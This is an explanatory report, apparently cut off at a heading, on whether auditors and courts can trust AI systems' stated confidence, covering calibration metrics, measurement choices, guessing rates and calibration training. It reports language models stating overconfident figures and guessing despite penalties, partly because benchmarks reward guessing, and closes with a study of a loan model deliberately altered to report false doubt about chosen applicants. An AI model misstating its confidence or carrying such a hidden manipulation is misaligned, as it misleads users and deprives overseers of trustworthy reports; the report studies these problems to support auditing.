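# Can auditors, regulators and courts rely on an AI system's own statements of confidence?

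## What an AI system's confidence report is and how it is checked

A confidence report is any statement an AI system makes about how likely its own output is to be right. It can be a number, as when a program that reads chest X-rays labels an image "pneumonia" and attaches 0.93, or a phrase such as "I'm fairly sure". A refusal to answer also counts if the system refuses because its confidence is too low. Weather forecasters have long published such statements about rain, and many of the statistical methods for checking them come from meteorology. AI researchers have adopted these methods with few changes.

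Outsiders have good reasons to want such reports. An auditor, meaning anyone who examines a system on behalf of a regulator, a customer or the public, cannot check a million decisions one by one, and confidence figures seem to offer a quick way to assess them all. A court deciding who pays for a harm wants to know how confident the system said it was beforehand, because a doctor who acted on an answer marked 55% is in a different position from one who acted on an answer marked 99%. But the figures serve either purpose only if they correspond to something, most obviously how often the system is right. Outsiders can test that, within limits set partly by statistics and partly by what the system's provider lets them see.

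### Where the figures come from

The oldest kind of confidence figure is a classifier's output probability. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into fixed categories (tumour or no tumour, will repay or will default), and its last step usually produces a number between 0 and 1 for each category. The calculation does not guarantee that inputs scored 0.9 for a category belong to it nine times in ten, so developers often fit a function after training that converts raw scores into better probabilities. *Calibration Meets Reality* (Sinaga and Nair, 2025) analyses two common methods: Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression, which assumes only that a higher raw score never means a lower probability. An outsider can see the classifier's figure if the developer displays it or keeps it in a log.

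Language models, the systems behind chatbots, produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every token that might come next, and the probabilities of the tokens in an answer can serve as a confidence figure. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take their geometric mean so that a long answer does not score low merely because of its length. However, these are probabilities of particular wordings, so the model divides its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris" even though both give the same answer to a question about the French capital.

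One way to measure a system's confidence is to ask it the same question repeatedly and count how many replies agree. If eight of ten replies name the same town, the confidence in that answer is 80%. Longer replies first have to be grouped by meaning. A technique called semantic entropy does this automatically by checking whether replies imply each other, then measures how widely they are spread across the groups. Repetition costs money, and a small number of repeats gives only a coarse figure. With four replies, the share that agree can only be 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.

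The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is, and researchers call its answer verbalised confidence. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) separates a numeric form, where the model writes a probability or score, from a linguistic form, where the reader infers confidence from hedging words. To check the linguistic form, an auditor must first turn words such as "probably" into numbers, and two auditors may choose different numbers. The numeric form can be coarse. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026), the open model Qwen3-32B stated only eight distinct confidence values when it classified the sentences of a standard sentiment dataset, and more than half of its confidence statements were exactly 95%.

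Finally, abstention is a refusal to give an output because the confidence falls below a set threshold. It depends on one of the other confidence figures, but an outsider who sees only the refusals learns only whether each case fell above or below the threshold. When a model reports few distinct confidence values, the operator has few thresholds to choose from. In the Qwen3-32B experiment, refusing 23.6% of cases left an accuracy of 97.9% on the rest. An operator who wanted at least 98% had to refuse 39.7%, because the model had reported no confidence value in between.

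### What an outsider can obtain

Methods that use verbalised confidence or repeated answers need only the text that any customer receives. Methods that use token probabilities need the provider to release them, and methods that read a model's internal activity need access to the model itself. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026), a benchmark of confidence methods for medical consultation, covered 27 widely used methods, of which 11 needed only the model's output and 16 needed token probabilities or other internal data.

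Token probabilities have become hard to get from the leading commercial models. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to remove requests for them unless the model's reasoning effort (how much it works on a problem before replying) is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer that setting, though the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna do. According to OpenAI, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol also reject "none", so they presumably have the same restriction. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a guide to trying its Claude models with software built for OpenAI's, lists requests for token probabilities as ignored and the field for them in the reply as always empty. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's developer forum, the user J_Kvt asked whether their absence from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash was a bug. The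 reply said that the models were working as intended and that the 3.X series no longer returns token probabilities.

Researchers who ask a model the same question repeatedly prefer to set the "temperature", which controls how random its replies are. OpenAI tells developers to leave out the temperature setting when reasoning is on, and Anthropic's models from Claude 4.7 onwards reject any value below the maximum of 1. With these models, an auditor can still ask a question fifty times, but the provider chooses how random the answers are.

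Without the provider's help, an outsider can judge a strong commercial model's confidence only from what the model writes about it, how consistent its replies are, and when it refuses to answer. A regulator or court with the power to compel disclosure could also demand other information about the model's confidence, if the provider had kept it.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence figures can be good in two separate ways. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the system is right: answers at 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. If c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a system is calibrated when

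P(Y = 1 | c = p) = p, for every value p that the system states.

Discrimination is how well the confidence figures separate right answers from wrong ones or, for a risk score, cases where the predicted event occurs from cases where it does not. (This report calls the unlawful treatment of people "unlawful discrimination".) The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

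To measure either property, an auditor needs a reference set, a collection of cases with known answers. The auditor runs the system on it, records each confidence figure and marks each answer right or wrong. The auditor then groups answers with similar confidence and draws a reliability diagram, which plots the share of right answers in each group against the group's stated confidence. The points for a calibrated system lie on the diagonal, and points below it show overconfidence.

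The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × |aₖ − cₖ|

Here n is the number of answers, nₖ the number in group k, aₖ the share of that group that was right, and cₖ its average stated confidence. The ECE is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, uses no groups at all. It is the mean squared difference between each stated probability and what happened:

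Brier score = (1/n) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better for both.

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers. It states 90% confidence in 600 of them, of which 480 are right, and 60% confidence in the other 400, of which 240 are right. Accuracy is 80% in the first group, ten points below the stated confidence, and 60% in the second, equal to the stated confidence. The ECE is therefore 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. For the Brier score, each answer given at 90% confidence adds 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong, and each answer given at 60% adds 0.16 if right and 0.36 if wrong. The total is 198, and dividing by the 1,000 answers gives a Brier score of 0.198.

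A second system might give the same 1,000 answers, 720 of them right, and say "72%" every time. Its ECE would be a perfect 0, but its Brier score would be 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016, slightly worse than the first system's. Nobody could use its figures to decide which answers to double-check, because they are all the same. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that any constant figure equal to the overall accuracy is calibrated but uninformative.

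A third system is the same as the first, except that someone has relabelled every 90% as 80%.

| System | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on 600 answers, 60% on 400 | 0.06 | 0.198 | 0.62 |
| The same, with 90% relabelled as 80% | 0 | 0.192 | 0.62 |
| 72% on every answer | 0 | 0.2016 | 0.50 |

The relabelling corrects the miscalibration but does not change the AUROC, because the answers stay in the same order. Poor calibration is often easy to correct this way if there are enough cases with known answers, but poor discrimination is much harder to correct because a simple relabelling cannot add a distinction that the original figures lack.

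The Brier score reflects both properties, as a decomposition Allan Murphy published in 1973 shows. The score equals a calibration term, minus a term for how far the groups differ in accuracy, plus a term that depends only on the overall share of right answers. For the first system, this gives 0.006 − 0.0096 + 0.2016 = 0.198. Because the last term is much larger than the others, comparing raw Brier scores across tasks can be misleading. On an easy task where 95% of answers are right, a system that says "95%" every time scores 0.0475 without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The score also measures more than calibration. A system scores 0 only if it puts 100% on everything that turns out true and 0% on everything that turns out false. This is a much stricter condition than perfect calibration, which is how Sinaga and Nair describe a score of 0.

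### Why the choice of score matters

A rule for scoring probabilities is proper if someone who believes the chance of an event is p gets the best expected score by stating p. It is strictly proper if every other statement does worse. The Brier score passes. Someone who believes p and states c expects a score of

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p),

and the right-hand side is smallest when c = p and only then. An innocent-looking alternative fails. If the penalty were the plain distance between the stated figure and the outcome, a forecaster who believed 80% would expect a penalty of 0.32 for saying so and only 0.20 for saying 100%. Such a rule encourages exaggeration.

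The ECE is not strictly proper either, because it does not penalise vague confidence figures. The relabelled system in the table separates answers that are right 80% of the time from answers that are right 60% of the time. If its developer replaced both figures with 72%, the ECE would stay at 0, but the Brier score would rise from 0.192 to 0.2016. If a regulator required only a low ECE, a company could pass by having its system report the same confidence for every answer. Kim and Kang recommend reporting the ECE with a ranking measure such as the AUROC, which would show that a constant figure does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

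The harm from miscalibration depends on how people use the figures. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to the user, a wrong answer −9 and a refusal 0. Answering is then better than refusing, on average, when p − 9(1 − p) is above zero, which means that p, the chance of being right, exceeds 90%. This follows a rejection rule that C. K. Chow worked out in 1970, which is the usual justification for abstention thresholds. If 90% of the 600 answers in the example were right, the user would break even, with 540 gained and 540 lost. With 480 right and 120 wrong, an overconfidence of ten percentage points, the user has a net loss of 600.

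In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) build a score that adds up what a user would gain or lose by answering or abstaining across a range of risk thresholds. They prove that only truthful confidence maximises the score's expected value. In their tests, language models with a similar ECE could score very differently, because some made highly overconfident errors that the ECE had averaged away. A contract or rule that relies on a single ECE limit could therefore miss such errors. But their score depends on an assumption about how much worse overconfidence is than excessive caution, and the right assumption for a search engine is unlikely to be right for a drug-dosing tool.

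### How many cases a check needs

A reference set is a sample, so the share of right answers in it varies by chance. If a system is right with probability p, that share has a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of √(p(1 − p)/n) over n independent cases. For a perfectly calibrated system at 90% confidence, the standard error is 3 percentage points with 100 cases and about 1 point with 1,000. Roughly 95% of samples fall within two standard errors of the true rate. An auditor who tests 100 answers given at 90% confidence and finds 85 right therefore has no firm evidence of overconfidence, because a perfectly calibrated system would often get between 84 and 96 right. With 1,000 cases, the range narrows to about 88 to 92%. In the worked example, the shortfall was ten points on 600 answers, or about eight standard errors, which is too large to plausibly be luck.

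The highest confidence claims are the hardest to check. A system that states 99% confidence but is right 98% of the time makes twice as many errors as its stated confidence implies, yet it has a 13% chance of making no errors on 100 test cases. Telling 98% from 99% reliably takes thousands of independent cases. A thousand variations on ten questions are closer to ten independent cases than to a thousand.

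Chance also raises the ECE, because the formula takes the absolute value of every gap, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out. A perfectly calibrated system tested on 100 answers at 90% confidence will show an average gap of about 2.4 percentage points by chance. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) uses a squared version of the error, with an estimator that has no such upward bias when the system is perfectly calibrated, and derives an interval around it. The guarantee holds in the limit of large samples, so an auditor with a few hundred cases should treat the interval as approximate. Even an approximate interval is much better than the ECE alone, which is all that most reports give.

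Grouping answers by confidence can hide errors. Suppose one group contains all answers with confidence between 90% and 100%. Half have 91% confidence and are right 99% of the time, while the other half have 99% confidence and are right 91% of the time. Average confidence and average accuracy are both 95%, so the group shows no gap, although every confidence figure is off by eight points. Lin and colleagues warn that the number and width of the groups can also change which of two methods looks better. However, in Kim and Kang's experiments on five open models and four sets of questions, switching to another way of estimating the expected calibration error (ECE) changed their comparison of verbalised and token confidence by less than 0.03.

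The marking scheme mattered more. Kim and Kang first counted an answer as right if, after tidying up the text, it contained the reference answer or the reference answer contained it. When they required an exact match instead, measured accuracy fell by about 11 points on average across 15 combinations of model and question set, even though the models' answers were the same. Strict marking alone could therefore produce a ten-point calibration gap like the one in the worked example, and a company and its auditor could honestly report different ECEs. An ECE is hard to use as evidence unless it is reported with the marking rule, the grouping and the number of cases.

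### Groups and single answers

Calibration depends on the cases as well as the system. Suppose a system reports 80% confidence on each of 1,000 cases. Of these, 800 are routine and it gets 90% of them right; the other 200 are unusual and it gets 40% right. Overall it is right on 800 cases, or 80%, so it is perfectly calibrated on this set. If the next month brings routine and unusual cases in equal numbers, its accuracy drops to 65% while its reported confidence stays at 80%, even though the system itself has not changed. An auditor therefore needs a reference set that resembles the cases the system will meet in use, and has to repeat the check when those cases change.

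The same example shows that a good average can hide a bad result for a minority. For people with unusual cases, the system reported 80% confidence but was right only 40% of the time. An auditor who tests only the overall figure will miss this gap, whether it is accidental or deliberate on the developer's part. Testing subgroups separately could reveal it, but each subgroup needs its own several hundred cases, and the auditor has to guess which subgroups to test.

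When a language model's confidence is tested, the wording of the request is part of the population tested. Kim and Kang measured the token probabilities of fixed answers while changing only the text that came before them. Average token confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. A correction they fitted in one setting did not carry over to the other. A company that tests confidence under a laboratory prompt and then sells a product with a different prompt has therefore not tested the confidence of the product it sells.

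Many AI systems now work as agents that carry out a task in several steps, and confidence figures for each step may not be enough to work out the chance that the whole task succeeds. Lin and colleagues show this with an agent that takes two steps, both of which succeed if the same coin toss lands heads. Each step succeeds half the time, so "50%" is perfectly calibrated for each. Multiplying the two figures gives 25% for the whole task, but the true chance is 50%. If the second step instead succeeds on tails, the step figures are still calibrated, but the task never succeeds.

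A single answer is either right or wrong, so "80%" describes how often answers are right in a group to which it belongs. The same answer also belongs to other groups, which can have different frequencies. In the example of routine and unusual cases, a second system might report 90% on the routine ones and 40% on the unusual ones and also be perfectly calibrated. A routine answer would then get 80% from one system and 90% from the other, and no calibration test could show either figure to be false. The second system is more useful because it discriminates between the two kinds of case, but its 90% is still an average over cases that differ in ways it has not detected. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and more data does not solve it.

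A court should not treat one wrong answer given at 90% confidence as evidence that the figure was misleading, since one in ten such answers ought to be wrong. Ten wrong answers out of ten would be overwhelming evidence that it was. To assess the confidence figure attached to an answer that caused harm, an expert would have to look at how the system did on comparable cases, and the parties may well disagree about which cases are comparable.

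Verbalised confidence raises a further doubt about the single case. Lin and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which language models gave plausible explanations for their answers but left out the feature that had influenced them. They argue that a stated confidence figure, which comes out of a similar process, might match the model's accuracy across a group of questions and still be an unreliable guide to its internal state on a particular one. They are reasoning by analogy from explanations to numbers, so this is only a possibility.

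## Language models asked how sure they are

Most language models that researchers have tested state more confidence than their accuracy justifies. Their stated confidence is still of some use because it tends to be somewhat higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The amount of overconfidence depends on the model, the questions and the method of measurement. A single study found expected calibration errors, which measure the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, ranging from 0.06 to 0.85.

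That study, *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), tested ten models. Two of its question sets make a useful contrast. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is harder, and the study used a fixed sample of 128 of its questions. The table gives results for five of the ten models.

| Model | Average stated confidence, GPQA Diamond | ECE | Average stated confidence, HLE | ECE |
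|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94% | 0.06 | 89% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5-nano | 68% | 0.09 | 51% | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 92% | 0.26 | 91% | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 0.14 | 86% | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 84% | 0.10 | 77% | 0.49 |

Gemini 3 Flash looks almost perfectly calibrated on the first set and badly overconfident on the second, HLE. Its stated confidence was only five points lower on HLE, so a user who saw only the confidence figures would have had little sign that those questions were much harder. HLE is unusually hard because its compilers removed questions that the leading models of the time could answer, and almost any model will look overconfident on a set chosen for its difficulty. But people also ask these systems hard questions, and they cannot always tell which ones are hard.

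In the two DeepSeek rows, calibration was better on both sets when the model reasoned before answering. None of the ten models is current, so the exact figures are a poor guide to systems now on sale.

Kim and Kang found a similar pattern in smaller models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Across five models and four sets of short-answer questions, the ECE of stated confidence averaged 0.433. The models stated an average confidence of 91% when they were right and 81% when they were wrong. The AUROC was 0.70, where 0.5 would mean that stated confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones. The stated figures are therefore somewhat useful for deciding which answers to check first, but the 81% can't be read as the probability that an answer is correct.

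### The same answers, measured differently

Kim and Kang mainly wanted to find out how much of such a result comes from the method of measurement. They asked each model 3,972 questions, requesting a short answer and the probability that it was right. They then kept each answer, stated probability and correctness mark fixed, and varied only how they measured a second confidence figure, the answer's token confidence.

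They placed each fixed answer after several different texts, including the bare question and the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a short guess and a probability. Token confidence was higher after the original prompt than after the bare question, and it also ranked correct answers above wrong ones more reliably, with an AUROC of 0.76 rather than 0.57. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70. So for the same models and answers, asking the model appears to work better than reading its token probabilities if researchers use the bare question, but worse if they use the original prompt.

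These are averages, and the result varied among the 20 combinations of model and question set. The ranking of the two figures reversed in 8 of the 20 when judged by AUROC and in 8 when judged by ECE, counting only reversals too large to be chance.

Kim and Kang then changed the prompt piece by piece. With only the question followed by the word "Answer:", the AUROC was 0.55. Adding an instruction to give only a short guess raised it to 0.72. Asking for a probability made almost no difference to the ranking. The short-guess instruction probably helped because a chat model otherwise tends to begin with a full sentence, so a bare "Paris" gets a low probability whether or not it is right. Once the instruction fixes the form of the answer, the probability depends more on its content.

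The next table ranks the choices by how much, on average, each one changed the difference between the two confidence figures when Kim and Kang measured token confidence after the bare question. For scale, the difference averaged 0.304 in ECE and 0.145 in AUROC.

| Choice that changed | Shift in the ECE difference | Shift in the AUROC difference |
|---|---|---|
| Text before the answer | 0.287 | 0.189 |
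| Marking rule (exact match or lenient) | 0.181 | 0.033 |
| Way of combining the token probabilities | 0.054 | 0.070 |
| Formula for estimating the ECE | 0.027 or less | not applicable |

Even this ranking depends on the set-up. When the researchers measured token confidence after the original prompt, the marking rule changed the ECE difference by only 0.005. After the bare question, token confidence was mostly below accuracy and stated confidence was above it. Stricter marking lowers measured accuracy, so it made token confidence look better and stated confidence look worse. After the original prompt, both were above accuracy, and stricter marking made both look worse by about the same amount.

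The effect of the preceding text was at least as large in four bigger models, with up to 72 billion parameters. It mostly shrank when the models chose from lettered options. The one exception was Qwen3.5-9B on a set of science questions, where changing the text still shifted the ECE difference by 0.343. An auditor could not have predicted that from the other four models' results.

An auditor cannot check a calibration figure without knowing how it was measured. If the auditor finds an expected calibration error of 0.20 and the provider reported 0.05, the auditor cannot tell whether the model has changed, the provider has misreported or the two have used different methods. The auditor needs the rule for marking answers correct, the way confidence scores were grouped, the full prompt (including any hidden text that the provider's software adds) and the settings used to generate the answers.

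Researchers, too, often leave out some of these details. Kim and Kang reviewed twelve published studies, covering fifteen methods, that compare stated confidence with a probability-based figure. The studies specified the preceding text for eleven of the methods and how token probabilities were combined for seven. The review was targeted, so it doesn't show how common these omissions are in the field, but one would expect more care in papers about measuring confidence than in marketing material.

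Some of these choices affect stated confidence less, because the figure is part of the reply and the auditor only has to copy it down. But the experiment does not show that the figure is stable. Kim and Kang used one main wording of the request for a probability, plus a variant with a scale from 0 to 100, so they did not test how changing the request affects the figure.

A further experiment tested whether the models' stated confidence changes with an answer's wording, by giving them an answer and asking them to rate how sure they were of it. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, they gave the reference version of an answer 11 points more confidence than the first alternative spelling or name on the answer list, though both were correct. For Qwen3.5-9B the difference was 22 points. The reference version is closer to how the models would have phrased the answer themselves, which suggests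 that their stated confidence partly reflects how familiar the wording is.

The models had trouble recognising supplied answers that were wrong but plausible. Kim and Kang paired wrong answers from another model with correct answers to the same questions. Across 12,540 pairs, the correct answer got only 6 points more confidence on average. It got less confidence in 22% of pairs and the same in 46%. Answers taken from unrelated questions averaged 18% confidence, so the models could recognise nonsense. An auditor would need help with the harder task of telling correct answers from plausible wrong ones.

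On questions that a model had answered wrongly, it rated its own wrong answer about as highly as the correct one. AI systems often review their own answers before a person sees them. If that review consists of asking the same model for a confidence figure, it will miss many of the errors it was meant to catch.

### When wrong answers cost more

A confidence figure is useful partly because someone can act on it. Wang and colleagues tested whether the models' own decisions followed the figures they stated. They asked each model for a confidence figure and told it that it would get 1 point for a right answer, get 0 for refusing to answer and lose λ points for a wrong answer. They varied λ from 0.1 to 100.

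By the abstention rule described earlier, with λ in place of the penalty of 9 used there, answering is worthwhile only when the chance p of being right satisfies

p > λ / (1 + λ).

When the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.1, a model should expect to score better by answering than by refusing if its confidence is above 9%. The threshold rises to 50% at a penalty of 1 and 99% at a penalty of 100. The researchers did not tell the models these thresholds. A model that used its own confidence figures well would answer almost every question when the penalty was low and refuse most hard questions when it was high.

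The models' stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty for a wrong answer rose. This is appropriate, because the penalty does not affect the chance that an answer is right. But the models also refused hardly any more often. On HLE, they kept answering nearly every question even when the penalty was high enough that, given their stated confidence, they should have refused. At penalties of 10 or more, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 acted in line with its stated confidence in only 12% of cases.

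The best model on this measure, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 62%, but this kind of consistency can be misleading. A model that answers every question and always states 100% confidence is perfectly consistent, even if all its answers are wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash stated an average confidence of 85% and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.73, so some of its consistency probably came from overconfidence.

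The researchers also told the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer, and to refuse if they were not confident enough. This changed almost nothing. Many companies deploy language models with instructions like this, and an auditor should not count one as a safeguard until someone has shown that the model follows it.

A model can produce an informative confidence figure and then not use it when deciding whether to answer, because the figure and the decision are separate outputs and training can shape one without the other. Suppose that patterns inside the model differ somewhat between answers that are likely to be right and answers that are not. A request for a number may bring out that difference, while the decision to answer may depend on something else, such as long training on questions where only an attempt could earn a reward. Nothing in the model's construction forces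 it to compare the number with a threshold before answering.

Another possibility, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge, is that the stated figure may poorly express the model's internal confidence, and the decision to answer may fit that internal confidence better. On HLE this would hardly justify the decisions, since accuracy was far below even the stated figures. Still, it means the experiment shows a mismatch between two outputs, the stated confidence and the decision to answer, but not what happens inside the model.

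An operator can avoid this problem by using ordinary software outside the model to withhold any answer whose stated confidence is below the threshold. Wang and colleagues calculated that this would have improved the scores of all ten models on HLE at penalties of 10 and above. They divided each score by 1 + λ to make results at different penalties comparable. GPT-5-nano had the largest gain, from −0.688 to −0.004, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the smallest, from −0.775 to −0.462.

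Even with the threshold in place, all ten models scored below 0 on HLE, the score a system would get by refusing every question. Much of the improvement must therefore have come from answering fewer questions, and it is little evidence of how well the confidence figures picked out the right answers. The figures were more useful on GPQA Diamond, where every model gained from the threshold and nine of the ten had a positive average score across all penalties. An outside threshold works as a safeguard only if someone has checked the confidence figures on questions like the ones the system will face.

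The same arithmetic underlies BAS, the score described earlier that adds up what a user would gain or lose across many thresholds. If every threshold between 0 and 1 gets equal weight, a right answer at confidence c earns c points and a wrong one earns

c + ln(1 − c).

A wrong answer then loses 1.40 points at 90% confidence and 3.62 at 99%, and the loss at 100% is unlimited. The Brier score's penalties are 0.81, 0.98 and 1, so it penalizes an error at 99% only slightly more than one at 90%. The heavier penalty gives no reason to understate confidence, because with a true chance p of being right, the expected score is c + (1 − p) ln(1 − c), which is highest when the stated confidence c equals p.

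### How often leading models guess

The penalty experiment did not include the strongest current models. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests and ranks AI models, has recent evidence about those models' guessing from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge it launched in November 2025. The current version has 3,000 questions, according to *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the firm's account of its methods. Each model gets one attempt at each question, answers in its own words and has no tools such as web search.

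The firm publishes a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals).

It is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not get right. A model that always declined when it lacked the answer would score 0%, and one that always guessed would score close to 100%. Artificial Analysis published the figures for three of the models below in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and those for the two GPT-6.2 models in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

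| Model | Developer | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | High | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | High | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Max | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | Max | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Max | 59% |

The effort settings are not matched, so some of the difference between Google's models and the others might come from how long the models worked on each question. We can't tell how much from the published figures.

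The rate covers only the questions a model did not get right, so it is not the share of the model's answers that are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% of all questions right, so its 11% rate applies to the remaining 42%, and it gave wrong answers to fewer than 5 in 100 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score (right answers minus wrong ones, per 100 questions) of 48 and a rate of 50%, which implies that it got about 65 right and 17 wrong and declined most of the rest. Roughly 7% of the answers Carbon gave were wrong, compared with 21% of Opus's. Opus had more right answers in total, so a user who checks every answer might reasonably prefer it, while one who cannot check would be safer with Carbon.

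AA-Omniscience measures guessing but does not collect confidence figures, so a wrong answer does not show whether the model would have stated 95% or 30% confidence if asked. The penalty experiment suggests that both happen. A model's guessing rate therefore does not prove that its stated confidence is well or badly calibrated. The rate does matter for abstention, because an operator who relies on the model to refuse when in doubt will get very different protection with Gemini 4 Argon than with GPT-6.2 Astra.

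The term "hallucination rate" also has no fixed meaning. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, and found that the company had changed its rate for the model from 4.2% to 2% within about three hours on the day of release. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of how the available model performs. A few days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for the same model at max effort. The 2% and 51% figures need not conflict, because the rate can differ enormously between hard factual questions and other material, or when the denominator changes. A contract's promise of a "hallucination rate below 5%" would therefore mean almost nothing unless the contract named the test.

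### Why models guess

One explanation, from Adam Kalai and colleagues in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), is that developers and testers have rewarded guessing. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and 0 by admitting that it does not have the answer. Any chance of being right gives guessing the higher average score, so developers who train and select models for high scores will end up with models that guess. Artificial Analysis made the same argument when it launched AA-Omniscience.

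Kalai and colleagues also trace some errors to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Facts that follow no pattern, such as a private person's birthday, are hard to learn from a few mentions, and a model that imitates confident text will sometimes produce a confident falsehood. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks give developers little reason to correct this later.

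The results above fit the explanation reasonably well. The models in the penalty experiment behaved as if errors carried no penalty, even after the researchers told them that errors did. Gemini 4 Argon shows that guessing is avoidable in strong language models. Neither result isolates the cause, because nobody outside the companies can compare two versions of the same model that differ only in how their developers rewarded guesses.

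Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks should deduct points for errors and state the deduction in the instructions. Wang and colleagues gave instructions of this kind to models that were already trained and saw almost no effect, so the proposal will probably have to work through training. The size of the deduction also matters. AA-Omniscience's net score takes off one point for each wrong answer, which makes guessing worthwhile above a 50% chance of being right. A model tuned to that score would guess far too often for a use where one error does as much harm as nine right answers do good, because guessing is then worthwhile only above a 90% chance. In the overall ranking published by the firm that runs the test, accuracy on it has twice the weight of avoiding guesses.

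### Training for calibrated confidence

Developers can also reward the confidence figure itself. Mehul Damani and colleagues do this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), using reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model tries many answers and becomes more likely to produce those that earn a high reward. In the usual version the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They have the model state a confidence c along with its answer and subtract a Brier penalty:

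reward = y − (c − y)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For an answer with a chance p of being right, the expected reward works out as

p² − (c − p)².

The second term is zero when c = p, so the model earns the highest reward by stating its confidence honestly. The first term grows with p, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence.

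An answer with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.3 under ordinary training, whatever confidence the model states. Under the new rule, the expected reward is 0.09 if the model states 30% and −0.40 if it states 100%. Because 0.09 is still better than nothing, the new rule trains the model to answer and state its confidence rather than refuse, and the operator can then apply a threshold to that figure.

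Damani and colleagues report that the method improved calibration without loss of accuracy, on both the kinds of questions used in training and other kinds. Ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. The improvement on unfamiliar questions matters more to outsiders, because a provider can't train on every task its customers will bring. It is still an average over particular test sets, so a hospital or bank would need results on its own cases.

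Stated confidence can probably become much better than it usually is, because the figures already contain some information, reasoning seems to improve them, and developers can directly reward honesty about uncertainty. The worst results on HLE are not enough reason to dismiss confidence reports as meaningless.

An auditor, however, has to judge a particular product, and there the sceptics have the better argument for now, because good results in one setting have often failed to carry over to another. Kim and Kang fitted a correction for token confidence to one prompt and applied it to another. The resulting Brier scores were 0.05 to 0.15 worse than those from a correction fitted to the second prompt, which were only 0.17 to 0.20. Gemini 3 Flash was well calibrated on one set of science questions but overstated its accuracy by about 50 percentage points on HLE.

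New versions also change how often models guess, and not always in the same direction. OpenAI's rate of guessing on AA-Omniscience fell from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. On the revised test it was 50% in October, then rose to 59% with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Google's rose from 4% to 11% between Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, although accuracy improved by ten points. An audit of GPT-6 Astra's refusals in September would have been a poor guide to its successor ten weeks later, so a customer who relies on such an audit needs to know which version it covered and when the provider switches to another.

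## A loan model that reports false doubt, and how an auditor can catch it

Most language models are overconfident, though no one intended it. A company can also distort a system's confidence figures on purpose, and may want to lower them. In *Confidential Guardian*, Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) imagine a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without refusing them. Its loan model reports low confidence on their cases, and the lender uses this to justify a slow review or requests for more documents, which deter many of them. Regulators see few refusals, so the lender is less likely to be accused of unlawful discrimination, and it can describe the extra checks as caution.

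The lender is hypothetical, but Rabanser and colleagues built the kind of model it would need. They proved that, for a common type of neural network, someone can always change the confidence on a chosen set of cases without changing the outputs on any others. They then altered models trained on several datasets, and accuracy hardly changed.

### The loan experiment

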